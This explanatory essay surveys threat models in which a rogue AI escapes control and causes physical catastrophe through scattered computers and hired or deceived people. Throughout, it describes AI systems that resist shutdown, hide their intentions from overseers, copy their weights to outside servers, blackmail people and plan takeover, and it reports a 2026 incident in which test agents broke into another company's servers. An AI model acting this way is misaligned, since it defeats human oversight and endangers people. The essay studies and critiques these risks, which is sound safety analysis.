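# Could a hostile AI attack through scattered computers and hired people? The physical sabotage scenario and its critics

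## What is the scenario, and what has to be true for it to happen?

The physical sabotage scenario is one of several accounts of how an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, an AI escapes its developer's control, runs on computers in many places, and causes harm on a very large scale by paying or deceiving people to do what software alone cannot. Nobody has observed the whole sequence. The scenario has been a thought experiment for most of its history, but researchers have begun to test some of the abilities it would require.

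*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for general readers from the Center for AI Safety, says that rogue AIs could "hire humans to perform physical labor and serve as armed protection for their hardware". The sentence appears in a short paragraph on ways such systems might gain power, alongside stealing money and copying themselves into poorly monitored data centres. It does not explain what the labour would be or why anyone would take the job. It is hard to dispute that this could happen, but how likely it is depends almost entirely on those missing details.

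### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or payments. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent, though the same model may power both. The model consists of its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, so "escape" in this literature usually means that the weights have been copied somewhere they should not be.

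A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. That does not yet make it dangerous. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary: good enough safety measures might still hold a misaligned system in check. A rogue AI is an agent that has got past such measures and acts outside the control of its developer and operator. (Hendrycks and his co-authors use the phrase more loosely, for any system that pursues goals against human interests.)

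The scenario involves an AI system outside human control, but accounts of "loss of control" differ on how far outside a system has to be. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such systems, starts from a definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It also quotes a policy practitioner who complained that the term covers a very wide spectrum, from a chatbot ignoring a guardrail to a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown across the globe. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in current models, does not count a single unsanctioned act in a test as loss of control. It requires both the capability to escape human correction and a propensity to use it.

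The definition affects which events in the news count as loss of control. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident. The next month, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, according to a technical report OpenAI published that August. Those agents were out of control for days in the everyday sense. But OpenAI moved to contain them once it had traced the attack to its own systems, so there was still a way to regain control, and the episode probably doesn't meet the stricter definition.

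A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. In Bollinger and colleagues' threat model, which is close to the sabotage scenario, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure in ways that lead to significant harm. They describe the agent with a template from computer security that covers the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. The agent has no target. It collects resources because they help it pursue whatever other goals it has, and it hurts people incidentally. The sabotage scenario also requires somebody or something to decide on an attack.

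### The links

Taken apart, the scenario needs all of the following.

1. A motive: the AI has some goal that a large attack on people would serve.
2. Escape: it gets out of the control of its developer and operator.
3. Hardware: it finds computers to run on, and keeps them.
4. Money and people: it can pay its way, and it finds humans who will act for it, knowingly or not.
5. Know-how: it can work out how to carry out a physical attack, and can get that knowledge into the hands of whoever does the work.
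6. Catastrophic harm: the attack succeeds on a scale far beyond ordinary crime or terrorism.
7. A failed response: people do not notice in time, or notice and cannot stop it.

The versions that end in human extinction or a permanent takeover (an AI gaining power that humans cannot take back) have one more requirement.

8. Independence: the AI can get by without human labour.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, divides the sequence differently. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes his team's attempt to construct a scenario in which AI causes human extinction, and lists four requirements. The AI would have to set extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, both persuade humans to help and hide its actions for long enough, and carry on once there were no humans left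 to support it. Vermeer does not list escape and hardware separately, perhaps because his team took a capable and hostile AI as given. It seems worth treating them as separate steps here because computer scientists have done much of the testing on those two.

According to The Sociable, a technology news site that summarised the RAND study, an AI needs either human help or generally capable robots to act physically. The scenario uses hired people instead of robots. If such robots became common, the scenario would lose its most distinctive feature, the reliance on hired people, and would presumably become easier to carry out.

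Some of the links support each other. Money buys computing time as well as labour, so an agent with plenty of money could make up for a shortage of hardware. In the version Hendrycks and his co-authors give, the humans also guard the hardware. Money may not make up for a lack of know-how in the same way. A physical attack could depend partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. It is an open question how much of this knowledge an AI could supply itself or hire people to provide.

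The first link, motive, contains two claims, that an AI would want power and that it would see mass violence as a good way to get or keep it. A common argument for the first claim holds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to seek money, computing power and its own survival, which the literature calls instrumental goals. Even if this is right, it only explains an agent like the model in *Signals in the Noise*, where harm is a by-product of accumulating resources. It doesn't show that an agent would attack deliberately, since an attack is risky and would draw attention to an agent that might do better by staying quiet.

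"Catastrophic" also needs a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed a finer scale for loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to undo. The scale runs from "deviation", through a "bounded" loss of control that does severe damage but that people can eventually contain, to a "strict" one that is both maximally severe and permanent. An attack that satisfied the first six links and then met a competent response would count as bounded, though it could still kill a great many people.

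Extinction would take much more. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. This is why his fourth requirement, that the AI can carry on without humans, matters so much. Even after society had begun to collapse, the AI would have to keep pursuing survivors with nobody left to maintain its machines.

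The Existential Risk Observatory replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that once humans lose control they will probably not get it back, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan and no reason to hurry. This is a reasonable point, because an AI that had already taken over could keep people working while it built their replacements, and would not need to be self-sufficient on the day of an attack. But the reply assumes the takeover, and people could still withhold their labour while the AI depended on it. The AI would still have to become independent of humans, only later.

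### Three neighbouring scenarios

The sabotage scenario is often confused with others that share some of its parts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has an advisory panel drawn from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, and a terrorist asking a model for help with a weapon as malicious use. The difference is who wants the harm. When a person uses AI as a weapon, that person already has the motive and can act physically, so the AI doesn't have to escape or recruit anyone. The serious objections to that scenario concern know-how and the model's safeguards.

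A person can also build an AI agent, give it a hostile goal and set it loose. Somebody tried this within about a month of GPT-4's release in 2023. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent named ChaosGPT, with instructions that included "destroy humanity". The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but got no further because it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or copy itself. It had a motive but almost none of the other things the scenario requires. Still, the case shows that even a good argument against machines developing hostile goals of their own does not rule out a hostile motive, because a person can supply one. If the agent then escapes its maker's control, the remaining conditions for the scenario are the same.

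In a gradual handover, people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems, because of competitive pressure or because the systems seem trustworthy, until oversight stops working in practice. This requires no escape or attack, so someone can find the sabotage scenario absurd and still think a gradual handover rather likely. Uuk and colleagues follow the 2025 edition of the safety report in calling this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which a system works to get around its overseers. Bollinger and colleagues summarise a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues that even incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over society without any coordinated bid for power.

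Bollinger and colleagues treat a case between these two as more urgent to monitor. An institution gives an AI agent legitimate access to a powerful system, such as military supply or an energy grid, and the agent exploits or mishandles that access. The agent doesn't need scattered computers or hired strangers, because its operators have already connected it to the physical world. Bollinger and colleagues argue that current systems already have the capabilities this requires. The more of the physical economy AI systems run with permission, the fewer computers and people a rogue one would have to recruit for sabotage.

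In a purely digital attack, the last of the three, an AI might steal money or data, or knock out services that people depend on. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an attack of this kind. Such an attack shares the early steps of the sabotage scenario but doesn't require hired people or laboratory or workshop skill. Attacks on the software that controls machinery fall between the two, because they use digital means to cause physical damage. Doubts about how much harm these attacks could do, and for how long, still apply, but doubts about whether an AI could recruit workers don't.

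### What "implausible" can mean

Critics of the scenario reject different conditions, so calling it "implausible" doesn't show which one a critic disputes. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the motive. He argues that natural selection gave humans their drive for dominance, and that a machine without that history need not share it. If he is right, the later conditions matter little unless a person gives the AI a hostile goal. His objection is one of principle, so more capable models do not in themselves weaken it.

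Vermeer's team set motive aside and asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction. They found that it would be very hard, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". They counted only the death of every human being, not global catastrophe or the collapse of society, so the RAND result does not support the belief that an AI could not cause a catastrophe. The same Scientific American article describes a nuclear war started by an AI as cataclysmic, but says some people would probably survive it.

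Other doubts concern what AI systems cannot do yet. *Signals in the Noise* cites a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues that tested self-replication, meaning a model's ability to set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Leading models managed many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. That was a fair reason to discount the hardware link in 2025, but it can stop being true as models improve, so anyone who relies on it has to keep checking.

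Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that threat models for loss of control rely on, and three authors independently rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They rated autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two available studies of it pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, though people often mistake "unproven" for "unlikely". The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

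The eight properties in the review cover only part of the scenario. Agency, self-preservation, reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not want) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal other than the intended one) bear mainly on motive. Situational awareness and strategic deception bear on escape, replication on hardware, and persuasion on recruiting people. None of the eight concerns the know-how for a physical attack, the scale of the harm or the human response, so even a much firmer verdict would have left the physical half of the scenario untested.

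## How have writers imagined an AI reaching into the physical world?

A computer program has no body, so every version of the sabotage scenario has to explain how the AI acts on the physical world. Writers have given different answers since 2008, partly because they were writing for different purposes. Some wanted to rebut a particular objection, while others wanted to test whether a story was still plausible after specialists had reviewed it, or to tell investigators what to watch for. A story that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

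### A very fast mind and one helper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, published the best-known early account of an AI reaching into the physical world in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering people who said that a fast mind is no great threat because a machine can act only as fast as the people carrying out its orders. Yudkowsky replied that physics allows much faster action than human hands do, since molecules interact in far less than a billionth of a second. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into using the slow arms to build fast ones.

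In Yudkowsky's story, the AI learns to design proteins that perform chosen tasks and sends the designs to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order. It also finds somebody online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the deliveries and combining them. This produces a crude molecular machine that takes instructions and builds a better machine, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things with atomic precision. Yudkowsky estimated that the whole sequence would take about a week. He assumed a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, so it could do more than 19,000 years of human thinking in that week.

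The helper does one simple job without having to understand it, and then has no further role in the story. After that the AI has what Yudkowsky called rapid infrastructure, meaning the ability to act on a large scale at its own speed, and it no longer needs blackmail, economic pressure or robot armies. It rearranges the matter of the solar system to suit its goal. People die because their bodies are part of that matter, without the AI hating them or attacking them in the usual sense. The story depends on a technology that nobody has, and whether biology would work the way the story needs is a separate dispute.

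Yudkowsky warned that adding detail to a story like this makes it less probable but more convincing, and he said that a mind with thousands of years to think would probably find a better route than his. On this view, if someone blocked one path, the AI would choose another. Finding a weak step in the story therefore doesn't refute the argument, which also makes the argument hard to test.

The same chapter also considers AI that is only as clever as a human genius. Yudkowsky wrote that one such AI would be about as dangerous as a hostile human genius, and so not very dangerous. He allowed that many of them together might fight humanity as a rival nation would, and might win. But he doubted that AI would advance from the level of an amoeba to that of a human and then stop. Fourteen years later, another writer based his main argument on the case Yudkowsky had set aside.

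### Hiding first, acting later

Before that, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had co-edited the 2008 volume, described a four-phase AI takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* and a reader's 2020 summary of the book both describe the phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI. Second, the seed becomes good enough at AI research to do most of the work of improving itself, and ends up far more intelligent than any human. Third, it prepares a plan in secret, hiding its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. Fourth, once it is strong enough that it no longer benefits from secrecy, it acts openly.

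Bostrom added the secret phase, in which the AI could take its time because nobody knows that there is a contest. Yudkowsky's AI succeeds because it is fast. Bostrom thought one could draw conclusions about the outcome without knowing how the AI would carry out the final phase, provided that it has no intellectual equals and that people have not arranged effective safeguards in advance.

Those are big conditions. Bostrom could assume the first, that the AI has no equals, because he expected a fast or moderately fast takeoff, in which a single project might leave all the others behind. If several laboratories have systems of similar strength, the argument needs another reason to think the other systems would not get in the AI's way.

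Later writers have also imagined the AI acting in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that a superintelligence would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident of winning with a first strike. Anything visible it did before then would probably be meant to distract people. MIRI tells such stories to counter the belief that governments would have time to respond once such a system was in use.

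### Hundreds of millions of ordinary workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a threat that doesn't require a genius AI. He asks readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, keep building AI systems that have human-like planning and research skills and that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He defers the question of motive and argues that they could win, by which he literally means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks anybody who accepts this should already be worried, because very few things in the world could end civilisation if they tried.

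Karnofsky goes over Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which includes hacking, manipulating people, getting rich and inventing weapons, and says many readers will already find that case convincing. His own argument instead assumes AIs that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that are dangerous because there are so many of them.

To estimate the number he uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which provides a way of estimating how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and how much to run it afterwards. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy, once trained, needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time that the training budget would buy:

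10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

So the computing used to train the system could run some 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparisons, this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same hardware could run all 300 million together, and if it took three months, the hardware could run about four times as many.

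Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is about ten times what the report expects anyone to have available in 2036, the year he assumes. He says that a later date would make the result larger. But the conclusion would hold even if the inputs were quite wrong. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million. The argument depends on training a model taking vastly more computing power than running it.

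The population would then grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks they might reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. He suggests that this would alarm most people, even though nobody on the other planet could physically touch us.

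Karnofsky grants that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, and he discusses in an appendix how they might cope. If AI had already spread through the economy, the systems would mostly behave well and wait, as people with a grievance against their government often do before a revolution. Meanwhile, they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories undisturbed.

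Human allies could give AIs a foothold in the physical world. The AIs might win them over with lies, threats, or the honest promise that AI will probably end up in charge and will treat its friends well. The allies would rent the servers and own the property, so on paper everything would belong to people. Alternatively, the AIs might stay on a company's own servers and fake the signs of useful work. Once the AIs had a headquarters with enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

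Karnofsky also considers a world in which people move slowly and use only a small part of the available computing power for human-level AI. This doesn't reassure him, because any AI that got loose could use the remaining hardware. It could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and earn money to expand. From the outside, this might look like some traders renting computers. The parts of the sabotage scenario appear together here for the first time: one escaped system, scattered hardware, money, and people who act for it.

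The 300 million figure supports this second scenario less than it seems to, because those copies run on the hardware that trained the model, which the developer owns. An AI on a few hacked servers starts with a handful of copies and has to acquire the rest without anyone noticing.

The scenario also depends heavily on the AIs coordinating. Some people object that many companies and governments would have AI systems, which would hold each other in check. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power is no help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together. That is right, but whether they would share goals and cooperate is the point in dispute. If the systems disagreed among themselves as people do, or if most of them kept serving their users, the 300 million AIs would not act as an army. Karnofsky is less sure about warning signs. He guesses that there would be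 some, but points out that in civil wars people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

### Stories that could fail

After GPT-4 was released, writers could extrapolate from a system that people used every day. In a set of four vignettes from 2023, a successor to GPT-4 trained in 2030 hacks, programs and persuades better than any human and thinks five times as fast, but it plans and makes decisions only at a human level.

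In the vignette closest to the sabotage scenario, a curious user tells the model to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Its drive to gather information grows until it overrides its safety training, and it breaks into other computers to gather information faster. The author limits it to thousands of copies rather than millions, because the largest data centres seemed too well guarded. The calculation is like Karnofsky's on a much smaller scale. Each copy needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 10¹⁸ FLOP per second of stolen capacity would run 2,500 copies, less than a hundred-thousandth of Karnofsky's population. Together, they would still do nearly 50 years of thinking in a week.

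The model then predicts that people will try to shut it down. It disrupts infrastructure to stop them, and could go on to attack governments with hacked drones and human accomplices. The author thinks humanity might well survive the fight, and doesn't say that the model wins.

Blame is shared more widely in the other three vignettes. In one, companies compete to run the most ruthless business AI they can get away with, and one such AI sells hundreds of millions of cheap household robots that it has secretly armed. In another, a government's hacking tool makes smaller copies of itself, some copies lose the instruction to stick to the target, and people permanently lose the use of their digital devices. In the last, terrorists steal a model that understands biology but has no hostile goal, recruit a few trained biologists and spend two years making a virus.

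The author thought none of the four stories was likely to happen as written, but gave each between a 3 and a 20 percent chance that something like it was possible. Biologists, a security researcher and computer engineers then commented on the drafts. The hacking and biology stories were harder to make work than the author had expected, which moderately lowered the author's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The stories about business competition and the runaway hacking tool came out as the most plausible, and the terrorist story as the least. Yudkowsky had needed only one imaginable path to rebut an objection, whereas these stories could also count against their author's view.

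### Robots in place of nanotechnology

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why an AI attack would be harder without nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's story, nanotechnology lets the AI build in secret, finish within weeks and kill everyone before anybody can respond. It also frees the AI from human labour and gives it more computing power than any rival. Ordinary robots are worse at all of this. People can see a robot factory and bomb it. Unlike humans, an AI that still runs in a few data centres also needs a constant supply of electricity.

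The post tries to tell the story without nanotechnology or superintelligence, because many readers find each improbable and the combination even more so. The AI first takes over one country and governs through human puppets. Its robots then build more robots, largely underground, with chip factories as the main difficulty. When this robot economy is big enough, the AI uses engineered diseases and the country's weapons to attack the rest of the world.

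According to the post, any story in which an AI kills everyone and goes on to rule depends mainly on the AI not needing human labour. An AI that still needed human labour might rule by enslaving people.

The building phase takes about a year, though the post doesn't explain how it reached that figure. The robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and the post concedes that hiding it could be difficult. Other AIs might also use the delay to take over countries of their own. The scenario replaces exotic technology with an industrial project that seems almost as demanding.

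*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that hacks robots built by companies instead of building its own. Several large firms are developing humanoid robots for warehouses, factories and homes, and an AI that hacked them could act in the physical world without hiring anyone. In the paper's scenario, one person releases a capable agent that has no safeguards. It copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money as North Korea's hackers do, and blackmails its opponents. It then uses the hacked robots to spread biological weapons and, once people can no longer resist, slowly rebuilds infrastructure for its own use.

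The three, who include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were writing about national security. They mainly propose that states deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects, and the story supports their claim that a single escape anywhere endangers every state. They call the story a simplified baseline and say that other plans might be quicker and rely less on robots.

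In their scenario, the attack comes first and the self-sufficient economy comes later, the reverse of the order in the forum post. Like the Existential Risk Observatory, they think the AI would have no need to hurry. Having time would help with the rebuilding, but it doesn't explain who would keep the power stations running in the first few months, when the AI has only the robots it managed to hack.

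*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a mostly gradual and largely legal takeover. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China each let their AI systems run factories and military research for fear of falling behind the other, so the AI has little need to steal hardware or recruit strangers. It attacks with biological weapons in 2030, when robots can already do the work.

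Yudkowsky returned to the idea of an AI using hired people in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computing power, and acts through people who mostly don't know what they are working for. It causes an epidemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour. Sable also needs people until machines can take over their work.

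The authors haven't abandoned exotic technology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, they treat living organisms as a guide to what very small machines could do. They also expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, compared with the million times assumed in the 2008 story. But in the book's story, such technology comes late, after a long period in which the AI relies on money and human help.

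### An agent with no plan of attack

In 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote a much more mundane story to help outside investigators. In it, an agent inside an AI company works out that the next round of tests may lead its developers to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing time through requests that look normal and copies its weights to outside servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual computing use and try to isolate the agent, several copies are running elsewhere and covering their costs with money earned online.

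No step in this scenario requires new science. Bollinger and colleagues judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. In one trial they cite, researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere asked an agent to write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded for about $1,000 with one human intervention, which turned out to be unnecessary, and it cut its own running costs tenfold without being asked. In a separate instance, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs afterwards. None of this was hostile, but a rogue agent would constantly have to get through procedures designed for people.

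Bollinger and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent keeps buying access to commercial AI services for its reasoning and never copies its weights. Such an agent would need money and accounts more than hardware of its own.

The story gives little detail on the parts that the sabotage scenario most depends on. Labour is among the things the agent accumulates, but the story never shows it hiring anyone and ends before anybody is harmed. Harm is incidental here, as it was in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, so the authors had no reason to describe an attack. In most of the versions written between the two, the AI attacks deliberately.

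### The versions compared

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI ability. On that view, Yudkowsky's week of molecular construction and the agent that pays its own server bills involve AIs of very different ability. The two scenarios don't really compete, and evidence against one may have little bearing on the other.

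Over the years, the stories have generally come to assume less of each machine and rely more on numbers, money and ordinary labour, though hacked robots and tiny machines both still appear in 2025. A human helper already appears in 2008, but runs only one errand. Karnofsky's allies hold property and rent servers, and Sable depends on human workers for an extended period. Greater reliance on people makes the early steps easier to believe but the later ones harder, because an AI that relies on many people for a long time gives them more chances to notice and has further to go before it can manage without them.

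| Scenario | Ability assumed | Source of hands | Means of harm | Speed | Need for humans afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) | One mind, a million times human speed | One helper, then molecular machines | Nanotechnology | About a week to the first machines | None |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | One system far beyond any human | Argument does not depend on it | Argument does not depend on it | Secret preparation, then open action | Argument does not depend on it |
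| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) | Human level, hundreds of millions of copies | Human allies, robots, military equipment | Superior military force | No fixed period | Not settled; people might be killed, enslaved or contained |
| Vignettes (2023), the physics-facts story | Superhuman hacking and persuasion, human-level planning | Human confederates, hacked drones | Attacks on infrastructure and governments | Weeks | Not discussed |
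| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* | Below superintelligence | People in one captured country, then robots | Several kinds of weapon at once | About a year to build the robots | None, because the robots come first |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | One capable agent that a person releases | Hacked humanoid robots | Biological weapons | No fixed period; slow rebuilding afterwards | None, if the robots suffice |
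| *AI 2027* (2025), darker ending | Superintelligence running much of the economy | Robots that governments let it build | Biological weapons | Attack in 2030, after years of growth | None by the time of the attack |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | One escaped system that later becomes far stronger | Hired and deceived people, then machines | Epidemic, later exotic technology | Gradual | Yes, for a time |
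| Bollinger and colleagues (2026) | Somewhat beyond current agents, in several copies | Labour is among the resources it gathers; no hiring shown | By-product of gathering resources | Weeks to escape | Yes; it depends on services that people run |

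## Why would an AI attack, and would it choose this way?

Karnofsky put off the question of motive, and Vermeer's team assumed a hostile AI. Anyone who finds the scenario plausible still has to explain why an AI would attack, and why it would work through scattered computers and hired strangers when it might have better options. Writers have put far more effort into the first question than the second.

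### Goals that help with almost anything

The usual account of motive goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts it. He argued that AI systems with very different purposes would share drives to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and stop anyone changing their goals. He also anticipated two parts of the sabotage scenario. A system could move copies of itself to distant places so that a local disaster would not destroy them all, and it could hire outside agents to do things it could not do itself.

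Bostrom made the argument more general with two claims. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might have a trivial goal. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had suggested, for example, that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

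Like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, such a machine would not need to hate anyone. But people might switch it off before it solved the problem, and an agent that expects this has a reason to act against them deliberately. The risk of shutdown therefore matters more for the sabotage scenario than competition for resources does.

Several researchers have tried to turn this argument into mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of such theorems to support predictions of catastrophe. One difficulty is that developers don't pick goals at random. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, illustrates this with a comparison he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel.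 Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but nobody concludes from this that a particular car probably won't work.

### Does somebody have to build the drive in?

Pinker set out his objection about evolution and dominance at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't determine which ends a system has. An engineer who builds a clever machine doesn't need to add a drive to dominate.

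Bostrom could accept most of this, since the orthogonality thesis also separates goals from intelligence. He and Pinker disagree about what follows from a harmless goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Pinker's point about evolution doesn't rebut this, because the robot's reason comes from its task. His objection works better against stories in which an AI wants to rule for its own sake.

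Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, raised a different objection in a public exchange with Russell in 2019. He said the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also argued that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people could correct bad behaviour when they saw it.

Russell replied with a toy problem. Suppose someone might switch off a robot on its way to deliver coffee, and the robot can disable that person without penalty. If the chance of being switched off is 10 percent, disabling the person raises the chance of delivering the coffee from 90 to 100 percent. A robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will disable the person, however small the risk.

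Russell's reply shows that the behaviour can appear without anyone building it in, but designers may still be able to remove it. Russell and his collaborators have proposed one way. If a machine is uncertain what a person wants, and assumes that the person knows better, it has a reason to let that person switch it off. So LeCun is right that the behaviour isn't inevitable. But developers don't write goals directly into today's models. They reward some kinds of behaviour in training and find out later what the model has learned. Carlsmith calls it "a notably open empirical question" whether they can shape a system's motives well enough this way.

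### When is an attempt worth the risk?

Even an AI that would benefit from more power might have good reasons not to seize it. The philosopher Carlsmith, who has also estimated the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, tries to work out when a takeover attempt would be rational for the AI.

Some of his conditions are about the AI itself. It has to make plans and carry them out consistently, and know enough about the world to consider takeover an option. It also has to care about results in the world over a long enough period, because an AI that has five minutes to bring coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes months.

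The rest of the framework compares the AI's options. A simplified version fits into one line. Attempting a takeover is worthwhile, by the AI's own standards, when

p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B

Here p is the probability of success, S is how much the AI values a successful takeover, and F is how much it values the result of a failed one. I stands for its inhibitions, meaning how strongly its motives weigh against the steps a takeover would require, such as lying or killing. B is the value of its best benign option, which might be to keep working for people.

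Suppose that S is 100 and that F and I are both zero. An AI that values cooperation at 60 should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it values a failed attempt at −50, the threshold rises to about 73 percent. If F is zero again but inhibitions subtract 20, the threshold is 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an AI could value power more than any other available outcome and still be right not to attempt a takeover.

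Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk leaves out this comparison because it assumes an AI that could take over very easily and by many routes. When success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, and even a slight preference for power may be enough. If training has made it averse to one route, it can take another. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over.

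A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* agreed that studying weaker AIs was useful but was more pessimistic about B. The commenter expected such AIs' values to have almost no overlap with ours and doubted that people could make them a credible offer in advance, so cooperation would be worth close to nothing to the AI. If B is 2, and the AI gives no weight to failure or inhibitions, a 3 percent chance of success is enough for it to prefer attacking. Whether an AI would attack therefore depends heavily on how good its peaceful options are, which people can partly control.

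### A plan that relies on strangers

The sabotage plan looks unattractive in this framework. If it needs 20 people, and each has a 95 percent chance of doing the job and telling nobody, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

This calculation assumes that each person's behaviour is independent of the others' and that a single failure ruins the plan. The second assumption is too strict for people who don't turn up, since an AI could replace them. It is more realistic for informants, because each replacement is another person who might go to the police.

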